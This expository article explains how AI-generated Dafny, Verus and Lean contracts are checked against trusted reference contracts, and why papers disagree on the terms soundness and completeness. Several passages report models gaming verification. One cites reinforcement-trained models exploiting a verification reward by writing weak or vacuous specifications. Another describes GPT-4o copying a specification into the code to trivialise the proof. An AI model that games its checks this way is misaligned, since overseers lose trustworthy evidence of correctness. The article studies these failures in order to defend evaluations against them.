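# Soundness and completeness checks between generated and reference specifications

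## Contracts, verifiers and reference contracts

Formal verification uses logic, rather than tests, to prove that a program meets its specification. The specification is a formal text, precise enough for a machine to check a proof against it. For decades people wrote specifications and most of the proofs by hand, which was laborious. The seL4 operating-system kernel reportedly took more than 20 person-years. Language models can now write the program, the proof and the specification. When a model writes all three, a finished proof means less than it used to, because it shows only that the model's code agrees with the model's own specification. One remedy is to compare that specification with another that people trust, and check whether each logically implies the other.

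### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification for a single function is usually a contract with two parts. The precondition is a condition on the inputs that must be true before the function runs. The postcondition relates the output to the inputs and must be true when the function returns. The caller must make sure the precondition is true. The function's implementer can then assume the precondition, but must make the postcondition true so that the caller can rely on it.

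The running example is a search. Given an array a and a key k, return an index i.

- Precondition P: k occurs in a.
- Postcondition Q: i is a valid index of a, and a[i] = k.

Positions start at 0. For a = [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, the contract allows i = 1 and i = 2. It rules out i = 0, because a[0] is 4, and i = 3, because the array has no such position. A program that scans from the left and one that scans from the right give different answers, and both are correct. For k = 5 the precondition is false, so any behavior satisfies the contract, including returning −1 or crashing.

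We write x for the whole input, here the pair (a, k), and y for the output, here i. The precondition is a predicate P(x), which is true or false for each value of x. The postcondition is a predicate Q(x, y) on the input and output together.

### The Hoare triple

The standard notation for "this program satisfies this contract" goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P{Q}R for a precondition P, a program Q and a result R. Modern texts move the braces and rename the parts. The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} asserts that if P is true before the program C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. For a program that returns one output C(x) for each input x, the triple comes to

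∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, C(x)).

Hoare qualified the notation with "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. This weaker guarantee is usually called partial correctness. Total correctness adds a proof that the program terminates.

### What Dafny, Verus and Lean check

Most current work on model-written contracts uses one of three languages. One is Dafny, a programming language with contracts built into its syntax. The keyword `requires` introduces a precondition, and `ensures` introduces a postcondition. The running example looks like this.

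```
method Find(a: array<int>, k: int) returns (i: int)
  requires exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == k
  ensures  0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == k
```

Dafny's reference manual explains that the verifier runs as part of the compiler. The verifier uses Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that automatically searches for proofs of logical formulas. Dafny tries to prove that whenever the `requires` clause is true at the start of the method body, the `ensures` clause is true at the end. It also proves that the code has no run-time errors, such as an index out of bounds or a division by zero, and that it terminates, except in loops the programmer has specially marked. Dafny's beginner's guide describes the result as a proof that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

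Verus does much the same for Rust, a language for low-level systems code. It also uses Z3, and Verus's overview describes it as building on ideas from Dafny and other verifiers. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* gives the example of a function, `octuple`, that multiplies an 8-bit integer by 8. Without a precondition, Verus rejects the function because the arithmetic could overflow. With the precondition −16 ≤ x < 16, Verus accepts the function but rejects any call that breaks the precondition, such as `octuple(20)`. When Verus checks a caller, it looks only at the called function's contract, not its body. Verus checks termination less strictly than Dafny does. By default it requires a termination measure on loops and recursive functions, but Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* advises treating this check as a lint, because it assumes that every function called along the way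 also terminates.

Lean is both a functional programming language and an interactive theorem prover. A person or a model supplies the proof, often with the help of automation, and a small kernel checks it. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms. A contract in Lean can be a pair of ordinary definitions. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks, includes one for deleting the element at index k from an array. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's size. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, the elements before index k are unchanged, and the later ones move one place to the left. A theorem states that, for every input satisfying the precondition, the function's output satisfies the postcondition. If the kernel accepts a proof of that theorem, the triple holds.

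The three differ considerably in automation, but in each, verifier acceptance essentially means that the code satisfies the contract supplied with it, whatever that contract is. The chapter on validating proofs in Lean's manual warns readers to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means, and a verifier checks only the first.

### Why acceptance cannot judge a contract the model wrote

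Take a program for the search task that is plainly wrong. It ignores its inputs and returns 0.

The verifier correctly rejects the program against the contract (P, Q). The input [4, 7, 7] with k = 7 satisfies P, but the program returns 0, and a[0] is 4, not 7.

Replacing the postcondition Q with `true` makes the verifier accept the same program, because every output satisfies `true`. Keeping Q but replacing the precondition P with `false` has the same result, because no input satisfies `false` and so there is nothing to prove. Such contracts are vacuous, that is, true for an empty reason. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating model-written Verus contracts, notes that any program satisfies the triple if the precondition is always false or the postcondition is always true.

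The additional checks in Dafny and Verus offer limited help. Under the postcondition `true`, they still require the code to run safely, but a function that just returns 0 does so. Under the precondition `false`, they have no effect, because the verifier assumes the precondition inside the function body, and anything follows from a false assumption. Verus's tutorial demonstrates this with the statement `assume(false)`, after which the tool proves that 2 + 2 = 5.

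In a larger program, the problem would show up at the call sites. No call could satisfy the precondition `false`. The postcondition `true` guarantees nothing about the result, so the caller's own proof would probably fail. But a benchmark task or training exercise usually consists of a single function, with no callers to expose the problem.

The postcondition `true` and the precondition `false` are the extremes of a scale that Hoare's original system describes with two rules, the rules of consequence. If a program satisfies a contract, it also satisfies any contract with a weaker postcondition (one that the old postcondition implies) or a stronger precondition (one that implies the old precondition). Loosening a contract therefore keeps all the programs that already passed and may let in more. A model scored by acceptance rate gains by loosening its contracts, and *Re:Form* (2025), a study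 of reinforcement learning on Dafny, reports that the trained model exploited its verification reward with weak specifications.

Most loosened contracts are harder to spot than `true`. Wang and colleagues give the example of a function that should return a shortest list from a collection S. The generated contract requires the returned list to have the minimum length, but not to belong to S. For S = {[1, 2], [3]}, it therefore allows [9], which has the minimum length but is not in S. The artifact still verifies, and a reader skimming the contract could easily miss the gap. Only 42.3% of all the accepted artifacts in their study passed three further checks without a flag, although a flag can also come from a contract stricter than the trusted one or from a failed proof attempt.

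In each of these cases, the prover correctly proves that the code meets the wrong contract, so a better prover would not help. Judging the contract requires information beyond the code and the contract themselves.

### The reference contract

The reference contract (P, Q) is the contract that evaluators take to state what the task requires. For the search task, it is the contract given above. The generated contract (P′, Q′) is the one the model writes for the same task.

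People usually write the reference contracts, or at least review them. For *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 Lean problems, annotators spent 25 minutes on average writing each reference and another 15 reviewing each other's work, or about 107 hours in total. Some problems took more than an hour. Ye and colleagues drew their references from student coursework and from existing Dafny datasets, which they translated into Lean partly by hand and partly with a model. At least two authors then reviewed every item. The time required is a real objection to the method. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to run generated contracts against hidden test cases instead of using reference contracts.

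The model must not see the reference while it writes its own contract. Otherwise it could copy the reference and pass any comparison, and the score would not measure whether it had understood the task. In CLEVER, the model therefore writes its contract from an ordinary English description alone. It sees the reference only after its contract is fixed, when it has to prove that the two contracts are equivalent.

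Models can also copy a contract into the code they generate. One CLEVER problem is to write a function that returns true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. Thakur and colleagues show that when the contract states this as a single computable expression, GPT-4o pastes the expression into the function body, and the proof then only requires unfolding definitions. They therefore wrote their references as logical propositions that Lean cannot simply execute.

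Both Lean benchmarks also require the final correctness proof to use the reference contract, even though the model has written its own. Thakur and colleagues do this so that the verdict on the code does not depend on how well the model wrote its contract. Ye and colleagues do it to guard against a model using the same definition for its code and its contract, which would make the proof trivial.

A reference is called "trusted" because of its role in the comparison, and it can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues state that they assume the reference captures the intended behavior. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER and found arguably erroneous references in 80 of its 161 problems, even though people had written and reviewed the set with some care. The CLEVER team accepted all of these findings.

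### Implication as set inclusion

Comparing two contracts means comparing predicates, and a predicate is easiest to picture as the set of values that make it true. For the predicate "k occurs in a", this is the set of all input pairs (a, k) where k occurs in a. A postcondition corresponds to a set of input-output pairs or, for a fixed input, a set of allowed outputs. "A implies B", written A ⇒ B, means that B is true whenever A is true. In terms of sets, this means A's set is a subset of B's, written A ⊆ B.

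Fix the input a = [4, 7, 7], k = 7 and consider three possible postconditions.

| Postcondition | Outputs it allows |
|---|---|
| i is the leftmost position of k | {1} |
| i is a valid index and a[i] = k (the reference Q) | {1, 2} |
| i is a valid index | {0, 1, 2} |

Each set lies inside the one below it, for this input and every other input that satisfies P, so each predicate implies the one below it. None of the converses holds, and one element is enough to refute each. For example, i = 0 is a valid index but does not hold the key, so "i is a valid index" does not imply Q. A proof that A implies B must cover every element of A, while a single element in A and outside B refutes it.

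The predicate with the smaller set is stronger because it rules out more values. The set for `false` is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so `false` implies every predicate. The set for `true` contains all values, so every predicate implies `true`. The program returning 0 passed for the same reason.

Allowing fewer outputs makes a program's job harder, while admitting fewer inputs makes it easier because there are fewer cases to get right. For example, a search that only has to work on sorted arrays containing k has less to do than one that must handle every array containing k. To demand at least as much as the reference, a contract must therefore admit every input the reference admits and, for each of those inputs, allow only outputs the reference also allows.

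## The two implication checks, clause by clause

The strength check consists of those two requirements, written as formulas. It holds when the generated contract (P′, Q′) implies the reference contract (P, Q). The converse check swaps the two contracts.

| Check | Precondition clause | Postcondition clause |
|---|---|---|
| Strength (generated implies reference) | P ⇒ P′ | P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q |
| Converse (reference implies generated) | P′ ⇒ P | P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ |

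The precondition clauses range over every input x, and the postcondition clauses range over every input x and output y. In full, the postcondition clause of the strength check is ∀x, y. P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y). A contract passes a check when both of that check's clauses hold. The checks are often called soundness and completeness, but which check gets which name varies between papers.

A generated contract might keep the search task's reference precondition but require i to be the leftmost position of k. This contract passes the strength check because its postcondition implies Q, but it fails the converse check because the reference also allows i = 2 when a = [4, 7, 7] and k = 7.

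A generated precondition can also be too strong or too weak. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with their task of deleting the element at index k from an array, where the reference requires k < size. If the generated precondition is k < size − 1, the strength check fails because the contract excludes k = 4 for an array of five elements. If the generated precondition is k < size + 1, the converse check fails because the contract allows k = 5 for the same array.

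If the generated contract passes the strength check, every program that satisfies it also satisfies the reference. To see why, let C be a program that satisfies the generated contract, and let x be any input for which P(x) is true.

1. The precondition clause gives P′(x).
2. C satisfies the generated contract, so Q′(x, C(x)) is true.
3. P(x) and Q′(x, C(x)) together give Q(x, C(x)), by the postcondition clause.

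An evaluator who already has the verifier's proof that the code satisfies (P′, Q′) therefore doesn't need a separate proof that it satisfies (P, Q). If the converse check passes, the same argument with the contracts exchanged shows that every program that satisfies the reference contract also satisfies the generated one.

### Why the precondition's implication runs the other way

In the strength check, Q′ is on the left side of its implication and P′ is on the right side of its own. The sides differ because a contract is itself an implication, P ⇒ Q.

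For the array [4, 7, 7], the reference allows only the outputs 1 and 2 when k = 7, because that input satisfies the precondition P, and allows any output when k = 5, because that input does not. If the precondition were narrowed to exclude k = 7, any output would be allowed for that input too. If it were widened to include k = 5, only outputs that satisfy the postcondition would be allowed there. So a wider precondition makes a contract stronger, while a wider postcondition makes it weaker. The propositional form of the contract, ¬P ∨ Q, shows the same thing, because P is negated and negation reverses inclusion.

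Ye and colleagues make the same point in terms of programs. If two contracts have the same postcondition, every program that satisfies the one with the wider precondition also satisfies the one with the narrower precondition. Binary search needs a sorted array, so it satisfies a search contract limited to sorted arrays but not one that covers all arrays. A left-to-right scan satisfies both.

Requiring both P′ ⇒ P and Q′ ⇒ Q is the wrong test of whether a generated contract is at least as strong as the reference, because it accepts some weaker contracts and rejects some stronger ones. The precondition `false` implies every P, so a model can pass by writing `false` and copying out a correct postcondition, even though a program that ignores its inputs and returns 0 satisfies the resulting contract. If the reference covers only sorted arrays and the generated contract covers all arrays with the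 same postcondition, the generated contract is stronger, but P′ ⇒ P fails. A model trained on this test would learn to write preconditions that exclude inputs.

This test makes sense if a specification is read as the conjunction P ∧ Q, an alternative that *Specification Matching of Software Components* (Zaremski and Wing, 1997) mentions in its catalogue of ways to compare contracts. Zaremski and Wing consider it reasonable for state machines, in which a transition takes place only if its precondition holds. Under this reading, a narrower precondition means fewer behaviors, and if P′ ⇒ P and Q′ ⇒ Q both hold, P′ ∧ Q′ implies P ∧ Q. But a function can still run when its precondition is false, in which case the caller has no guarantee about the result. This is why a function's specification is usually read as the implication P ⇒ Q.

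### Where the order comes from

Both implications appear in Hoare's 1969 rules of consequence. Hoare introduced the rules as steps inside a proof about one program. His worked example, a program that divides by repeated subtraction, uses the precondition rule twice, each time to replace a precondition with one that implies it. Here, the rules start from a proof of {P′} C {Q′}. If P ⇒ P′, the precondition rule gives {P} C {Q′}. If Q′ ⇒ Q as well, the postcondition rule gives {P} C {Q}. These two conditions match the strength check, except that the strength check also assumes P in its postcondition clause.

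The next step was to compare specifications directly, before any program exists. *Programming from Specifications*, Morgan's 1990 textbook, defines one specification as a refinement of another if it is better for the client. Clients want a program to do more and to work in more situations, while programmers want more freedom and more information about the circumstances in which the program will run. Under one law, strengthening the postcondition is a refinement if the new postcondition implies the old. Under the other, weakening the precondition is a refinement if the old precondition implies the new.

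Morgan's running example is the square root. The initial specification asks for some y with y² = x, for x between zero and a fixed bound. Requiring y to be non-negative refines it, because a client with a non-negative root still has a root. Dropping the upper bound on x refines it again, because the program now works for larger inputs. The specification with precondition `false` and postcondition `true` is at the bottom of the refinement order. Morgan calls it *abort* and describes it as the worst of all for the client. Every specification refines it, so the mistaken test with P′ ⇒ P passes contracts that are as weak as possible. *Magic*, with precondition `true` and postcondition `false`, is at the top. It refines every specification, and no computer can execute it.

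Object-oriented programming arrived at the same two implications through the problem of defining subtypes. A type S is a subtype of T if an object of type S can be used wherever a program expects one of type T. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, require this of behavior as well as of type signatures. For each method, the supertype's precondition must imply the subtype's, and the subtype's postcondition must imply the supertype's. Any call that was legal on the supertype object is then legal on its replacement, and the supertype's postcondition holds afterwards. In their example, a stack is a subtype of a bag, because a bag's removal method may return any element and a stack's returns the most recent one. A program written for a stack may fail if given a bag, since it may depend on getting the most recent element.

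Liskov and Wing note that their rules mirror the older rules for types. A method in a subtype must accept every argument type the original accepts (contravariance) and return only results that the original's result type allows (covariance). An argument type restricts inputs as a precondition does, though more crudely, so a subtype may loosen either one but not tighten it.

Zaremski and Wing then gathered such relations into one system, which they applied mainly to searching a software library. A programmer writes a query describing the function needed, and a theorem prover looks for library functions whose specifications match. One query describes a function that takes a container with fewer than 50 elements and returns a container with one more element. The library's stack function `push` has no precondition, and its postcondition says that the result is the old container with the new element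 inserted. Its precondition is therefore weaker than the query's and its postcondition is stronger, and the prover confirms the match without help.

Six of their eight relations compare either the whole contracts or both clauses. In the notation used here, the library function corresponds to the generated contract and the query to the reference.

| Match | Condition | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pre/post | P ⇔ P′ and Q ⇔ Q′ | all four implications in Wang and colleagues |
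| Plug-in | P ⇒ P′ and Q′ ⇒ Q | Liskov and Wing's two rules |
| Guarded plug-in | P ⇒ P′ and P′ ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q | Zaremski and Wing's own rule for subtypes |
| Exact predicate | (P ⇒ Q) ⇔ (P′ ⇒ Q′) | equivalence of whole contracts |
| Generalized | (P′ ⇒ Q′) ⇒ (P ⇒ Q) | strength of whole contracts |
| Specialized | (P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (P′ ⇒ Q′) | converse for whole contracts |

The other two relations drop the precondition comparison and keep only a postcondition clause, with or without the assumption P′. They suit a programmer willing to test the precondition before every call. They would be a poor way to judge a model-generated contract, because when P′ is `false`, any postcondition satisfies the version that assumes P′.

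The table does not include the strength check that Ye and colleagues use, which assumes P in the postcondition clause. Zaremski and Wing discuss it in another form in their treatment of subtyping, as a rule due to Dhara and Leavens that combines the clause P ⇒ P′ with generalized match. Comparing clauses with whole contracts shows that the two forms are the same.

### Clauses, input-output pairs and programs

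"The generated contract implies the reference" has at least three formal readings. The clause-wise form is the strength check from the opening table. The pointwise form compares the contracts as wholes, at each pair of an input and an output:

∀x, y. (P′(x) ⇒ Q′(x, y)) ⇒ (P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)).

The program-level form says that every program C satisfying the generated contract satisfies the reference:

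∀C. {P′} C {Q′} ⇒ {P} C {Q}.

Published methods often define a specification's strength in one form and check it in another. Ye and colleagues define it using sets of programs, and Wang and colleagues use sets of accepted input-output pairs, but both then check clauses.

The clause-wise and pointwise forms agree almost everywhere. To find where they part, fix an input x and consider what each form requires there.

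- If P(x) is false, neither form requires anything. Every implication with P(x) on its left is true, and so is P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y).
- If P(x) and P′(x) are both true, the pointwise form reduces to Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) for every y. The clause-wise form requires the same, since its precondition clause already holds.
- If P(x) is true and P′(x) is false, the clause-wise form fails, because P ⇒ P′ fails. In the pointwise form, P′(x) ⇒ Q′(x, y) is true for every y, so the form holds at x exactly when Q(x, y) is true for every y.

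The two forms can therefore disagree only at an input that the reference admits but the generated contract excludes, and for which Q allows every output. There the pointwise form passes and the clause-wise form fails, so a contract that passes clause by clause always passes pointwise. The case split also covers the rule of Dhara and Leavens, which adds the clause P ⇒ P′ to the pointwise form. This clause rules out the case of disagreement, so what remains is the strength check.

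A common style of writing contracts produces references whose postcondition allows every output for some admitted input. For example, a search reference may have the precondition `true` and the postcondition "if k occurs in a, then i is a valid index and a[i] = k", which allows any output when the key is missing. If the generated contract instead puts "k occurs in a" in the precondition, as in the running example, the two contracts give the same answer at every input-output pair, so they are pointwise equivalent. But `true` does not imply "k occurs in a", so the clause-wise strength check fails. If the two contracts trade places, the converse check fails, so in either case a model can lose marks for where it puts a condition.

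The clause-wise form gives the better answer for a verifier that proves termination and the absence of crashes, while the pointwise form is better if only the returned values count. Consider a program that scans an array from the left until it reaches k and never checks whether the array has ended. It works if k is present, but runs off the end and crashes if k is missing. Under the precondition "k occurs in a", Dafny can accept the program, because the contract excludes the inputs that crash it. Under the precondition `true`, Dafny rejects it, because the program must return some value for every input, even if any value will do. Morgan's extreme specifications show the same distinction. *Abort* has precondition `false` and postcondition `true`, and guarantees nothing. *Choose* has `true` for both, and Morgan ranks it slightly higher because the program must at least terminate. The pointwise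 form cannot distinguish them, since `false` ⇒ `true` and `true` ⇒ `true` are both true.

Evaluators usually want to know whether the program-level form holds, and it follows directly from the pointwise form. The converse is true if at least one program satisfies the generated contract. Suppose the pointwise form fails at some input x₀ and output y₀. Then the generated contract allows y₀ for x₀, while the reference admits x₀ and forbids y₀. Any program that satisfies the generated contract can be changed at x₀ alone to return y₀. The changed program still satisfies the generated contract but violates the reference, so the program-level form fails too. If no program satisfies the generated contract, the program-level form holds automatically, even if the pointwise form fails. The program-level form is also awkward to check directly because it ranges over all programs. The other forms range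 only over inputs and outputs, so a prover such as Z3 or Lean can work with them.

### What to assume when comparing postconditions

The remaining choice is the guard, the precondition that the postcondition clause assumes. People write postconditions with admitted inputs in mind, so what a postcondition requires for other inputs is often unintended. Comparing Q with Q′ for every input, as Liskov and Wing do in their rule, would be simpler, but it would include those unintended requirements.

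Zaremski and Wing had this problem in their own examples. One query asks for a function that takes a non-empty container and returns a container with one element fewer. The library function `pop`, which removes the last element of a stack, should match. Without a guard, the proof fails because it must also show that removing the last element of an empty stack reduces its size by one. The stack and the bag fail to match as subtype and supertype for the same reason. Both proofs succeed once the stack is assumed to be non-empty.

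The checks assume the precondition of the library function, which corresponds to P′. This guard makes the strength check stricter than necessary. Consider a generated contract for search that does everything the reference does and also covers missing keys. Its precondition is `true`, and its postcondition requires i to be a position of k if k occurs in a, and −1 otherwise. With P′ as the guard, the contract fails because the comparison includes missing keys, where Q′ allows −1 and Q does not. Using P instead would limit the comparison to inputs that the reference admits, and the contract would pass.

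Using P as the guard also loses nothing that P′ offers. The precondition clause has already established P ⇒ P′, so a proof that assumes P can use P′ too. In the `pop` example, both preconditions require a non-empty container, so either guard works. Zaremski and Wing say they chose the library function's precondition because the proof is likely to need it. That reason applies when a match drops the precondition clause, because P then no longer guarantees P′.

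Both *Re:Form* and Ye et al. use P in the strength check. *Re:Form* writes the clause as P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q), which is equivalent to P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q.

Exchanging the contracts for the converse check turns the guard P into P′, but Ye and colleagues keep P. The two guards can give different results when the generated precondition is too narrow. Suppose a model writes the precondition "k occurs exactly once in a" and the postcondition "i is the leftmost position of k". When k occurs only once, its leftmost position is its only position, so every program that satisfies the reference satisfies this contract. The converse check with guard P′ correctly passes it. With guard P, the contract fails because the comparison includes [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, where the reference allows i = 2 and the generated postcondition does not.

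Ye and colleagues report separate results for preconditions and postconditions, and using P as the guard keeps the result for Q′ independent of what the model wrote for P′. If the guard were P′ and the model wrote `false`, the clause P′ ∧ Q ⇒ Q′ would be true whatever Q′ is, and the postcondition would get full marks in the converse direction without being compared with anything. That result is right for the contract as a whole, since every program satisfies a contract with the precondition `false`, but it is useless as a score for the postcondition.

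Wang and colleagues use no guard in either direction. They check P ⇒ P′ and Q′ ⇒ Q for strength, and P′ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q′ for the converse. They acknowledge that these implications are sufficient but not necessary for the inclusions they want to establish. The advantage is that each implication mentions only preconditions or only postconditions, so a failure can be traced to one clause of the contract. They also consider assuming both preconditions, P ∧ P′, when comparing postconditions. They call this more precise but decide against it because a failure would then involve both clauses and its direction would be harder to interpret.

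An unguarded comparison can reject a contract that is equivalent to the reference. Suppose the generated precondition is "k occurs in a", as in the reference, and the generated postcondition Q′ redundantly repeats that condition: "if k occurs in a, then i is a valid index and a[i] = k". For a = [4, 7, 7] and k = 5, Q′ allows i = 0 but the reference postcondition Q does not, so Q′ ⇒ Q fails at an input that both preconditions exclude.

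The next table collects the three search contracts. Each of them should pass the check named in its column.

| Guard | Repeated condition (strength) | −1 for a missing key (strength) | Leftmost, k occurs once (converse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P in both checks | passes | passes | fails |
| P for strength, P′ for the converse | passes | passes | passes |
| P ∧ P′ in both checks | passes | passes | passes |
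| None | fails | fails | fails |

The guard P ∧ P′ works as well as exchanging P and P′. If the strength check's precondition clause holds, every input in P is also in P′, so P ∧ P′ equals P. If the converse check's precondition clause holds, P ∧ P′ equals P′. If either check's precondition clause fails, that check fails regardless of its postcondition clause. The formula that Wang and colleagues set aside would therefore have given the same verdicts as the exact definitions, though its failures would have been harder to read.

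It is hard to say how often the missing guard changed a verdict in their study. At least one of their checks flagged 3,790 accepted artifacts, and 2,083 of these were flagged only because of rejected implications, with neither a counterexample nor a proof that the contract is vacuous. Some of these contracts may differ from the reference only on inputs that no precondition allows. Others may have real defects that the test cases missed, or may satisfy implications that the solver failed to prove.

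Equivalence does not depend on whether the guard is P, P′ or P ∧ P′. It requires both precondition clauses, so P and P′ must describe the same inputs, which makes the three guards equivalent. Two evaluators who choose different guards from these three can disagree about whether a contract passes the strength check or the converse check taken alone, but not about whether it passes both. An evaluator who uses no guard can still disagree with them about equivalence, as the contract with the repeated condition shows.

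## Why papers use "soundness" and "completeness" in opposite senses

Two evaluators can also run the same check and call it soundness in one case and completeness in the other. The words come from logic, where a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it proves all of them. To apply them to a contract, an author has to decide what corresponds to the statements, and several choices are reasonable.

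### One word for opposite implications

For Ye and colleagues, a sound specification is "small enough" to cover only correct programs. They conclude that a generated precondition P′ is sound exactly when the reference precondition P implies it (P ⇒ P′). Wang and colleagues call a contract sound if it is "equivalent to or stronger than" the reference, which also requires P ⇒ P′. Agarwal and colleagues instead call a precondition sound "if it does not accept any invalid inputs", which is P′ ⇒ P. Each group uses "complete" for the reverse of its own definition of "sound".

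The same precondition can therefore get opposite labels. In the array-deletion task, where the reference requires k < size, the precondition k < size − 1 is unsound but complete for Ye and colleagues, and sound but incomplete for Agarwal and colleagues.

The three groups use both terms the same way for postconditions. A generated postcondition is sound if every output it allows is correct, that is, P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q, although Wang and colleagues leave out the guard P. In the search task, all three groups would call "i is a valid index" unsound and "i is the leftmost position of k" incomplete.

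### Obligations and legal pairs

The disagreement is hard to spot because the general definitions look alike. Wang and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both call a generated contract sound if the standard accepts every input-output pair that the contract accepts, but they differ on what it means for a contract to accept a pair.

Wang and colleagues read a contract as the implication P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), so the contract accepts any output y when the input x violates the precondition P.

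Agarwal and colleagues read a contract as a set of legal pairs, each a valid input with a correct output for it. A pair is legal when P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) holds, so an input outside the precondition has no legal output.

Two variants of the search contract show the effect. The narrow contract keeps the reference postcondition but requires the first element of a to be k. The wide contract is the earlier one that also covers missing keys, with the precondition `true` and the answer −1 when k is absent. For a = [4, 7, 7], the contracts accept these outputs:

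| Contract | k = 7, obligation | k = 7, legal pairs | k = 5, obligation | k = 5, legal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | all | none |
| Narrow | all | none | all | none |
| Wide | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | −1 | −1 |

At k = 7, the narrow contract accepts more than the reference under the obligation reading, so it is unsound. Under the legal-pairs reading it accepts less, so it is incomplete. The wide contract differs from the reference at k = 5, where it is incomplete under the obligation reading and unsound under the legal-pairs reading.

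The postcondition labels agree because both readings reduce to Q wherever the precondition is true. Ye and colleagues use sets of programs, which lead to the same labels as the obligation reading because a program satisfies a contract exactly when every pair it produces meets the obligation.

The legal-pairs reading suits Agarwal and colleagues' task of translating programming-contest problems into formal specifications. The limits on the input are part of the problem statement, and a translation can make them too strict or too loose. Their main score requires a specification to pass tests of both clauses in both directions, so swapping the labels would not change it. The labels matter when someone relies on soundness alone. A contract with the precondition `false` and a copied postcondition has no legal pairs, so it is sound under this reading, and every program satisfies it.

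### Does an unsound precondition let wrong programs verify?

Agarwal and colleagues state that if soundness fails, a program that verifies against the formal specification may still be incorrect, and that if completeness fails, a correct program may fail to verify. This is right for postconditions, but for preconditions they attach each label to the wrong consequence.

A program that ignores its inputs and returns 0 verifies against the narrow contract, because that contract only admits inputs with k in position 0. For [4, 7, 7] and k = 7, the program still returns 0, which the reference forbids. The narrow precondition therefore allows a wrong program to verify. Agarwal and colleagues would still call the precondition sound, because it accepts no invalid input, and they call its defect incompleteness.

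The wide contract has an unsound precondition in their sense, because it admits k = 5. It still accepts no wrong program, because any program that satisfies it must return a position of k whenever k occurs, which is all the reference requires. However, it can reject a correct program, such as the scan that never checks for the end of the array and crashes when the key is missing.

Agarwal and colleagues' own example works the same way. The task is to find the leftmost position of k in a sorted array, or return −1 if k is missing. They label one flawed precondition incomplete because it requires a strictly increasing array and so rejects the valid input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. A key occurs at most once in a strictly increasing array, so a binary search that returns the first match it finds would satisfy the contract. On the rejected array with k = 20, that program checks the middle element first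 and returns 2, but the correct answer is 1.

Another flawed precondition in the illustration checks only the array's length. It admits unsorted arrays, so the paper labels it unsound. A correct binary search would fail to verify against it, but a left-to-right scan could verify and would also be correct for the original task.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the consequences correctly when they discuss particular failures. In one contest problem, the input is guaranteed to have at least n − 1 of its n rectangles sharing a common point. Two models left this guarantee out of their preconditions. Agarwal and colleagues write that the omission would block later verification, because the output can't be proved correct without the guarantee. They apply the warning about verified but incorrect code only to weak postconditions.

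### When the program is the standard

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write Dafny contracts for existing code, and it judges them against the program itself rather than against a reference contract or a problem statement, the standards discussed so far. A specification is sound if "every behavior that the program can produce satisfies the specification", and complete if it allows no other behavior. When Dafny accepts a specification for the program, that proves the specification is sound in this sense. The postcondition `true` is sound for every program.

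Their example is a method that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 for an empty array. The contract requires a non-empty array and guarantees a result at least as large as every element. The method verifies against this contract, so the contract is sound, but it is incomplete in two ways. The postcondition allows a result of 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and the precondition excludes the empty array, which the method handles. Huang and colleagues use the obligation reading, under which excluding an input means allowing any output for it.

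Huang and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both call an overly strong precondition incomplete, but for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues read contracts as legal pairs, while Huang and colleagues read them as obligations but attach "sound" to the opposite inclusion, which also reverses their labels for postconditions.

A complete contract in this sense allows only what the program actually does. The reference contract for the search task is incomplete relative to a left-to-right scan, because it also allows positions other than the leftmost. A contract that exactly describes a buggy program is both sound and complete. Huang and colleagues accept this, saying that their notions measure how tightly a specification describes the implementation and don't capture intent that is missing from the code.

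Taken literally, the definition also means that if a search crashes on missing keys, no contract that verifies for it can be complete. The search produces no output for a missing key such as k = 5, while a contract that excludes this input accepts every output for it. The tests that Huang and colleagues use avoid this problem because they come only from runs in which the program returned a result.

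Papers also disagree on the names when they take the program as the standard. Wang and colleagues define both words relative to a program before they turn to reference contracts. They call a specification complete if it excludes none of the program's correct behaviors, which is what Huang and colleagues call sound. Both usages fit the logician's meaning. Wang and colleagues' usage fits if each accepted input-output pair counts as a statement that the output is right for the input, because a sound contract then accepts only right pairs. Huang and colleagues' usage fits if the contract itself is a statement about the program, because a sound contract is then a true one, and a complete contract captures everything about the program's outputs.

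### Labels from bug finding and testing

In bug finding, soundness means that alarms can be trusted. In *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025), models write contracts for Python functions, and a verifier searches for inputs on which the code violates them. The paper calls a contract sound if it admits only valid inputs and the correct output for each of them satisfies its postcondition, so every violation of a sound contract is a real bug. It calls a contract complete if every buggy program violates it.

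Soundness here is the converse check, with the reference implementation's output as the only one that Q allows. Completeness is the strength check at the program level, because if every buggy program violates the contract, every program that satisfies it is correct. Ye and colleagues use the two words the other way around.

Richter and Wehrheim treat an overly wide precondition as unsound because of their emphasis on alarms. One of their tasks is to find the largest prime factor of n, where n is greater than 1 and not prime. A model prompted only for a postcondition wrote one requiring the result to be a prime factor of n, and the verifier reported n = 1 as a bug in the correct reference code. Across three models, between 75.8% and 82.0% of the specifications written from such prompts were unsound because they admitted invalid inputs. Ye and colleagues would count the same defect against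 completeness.

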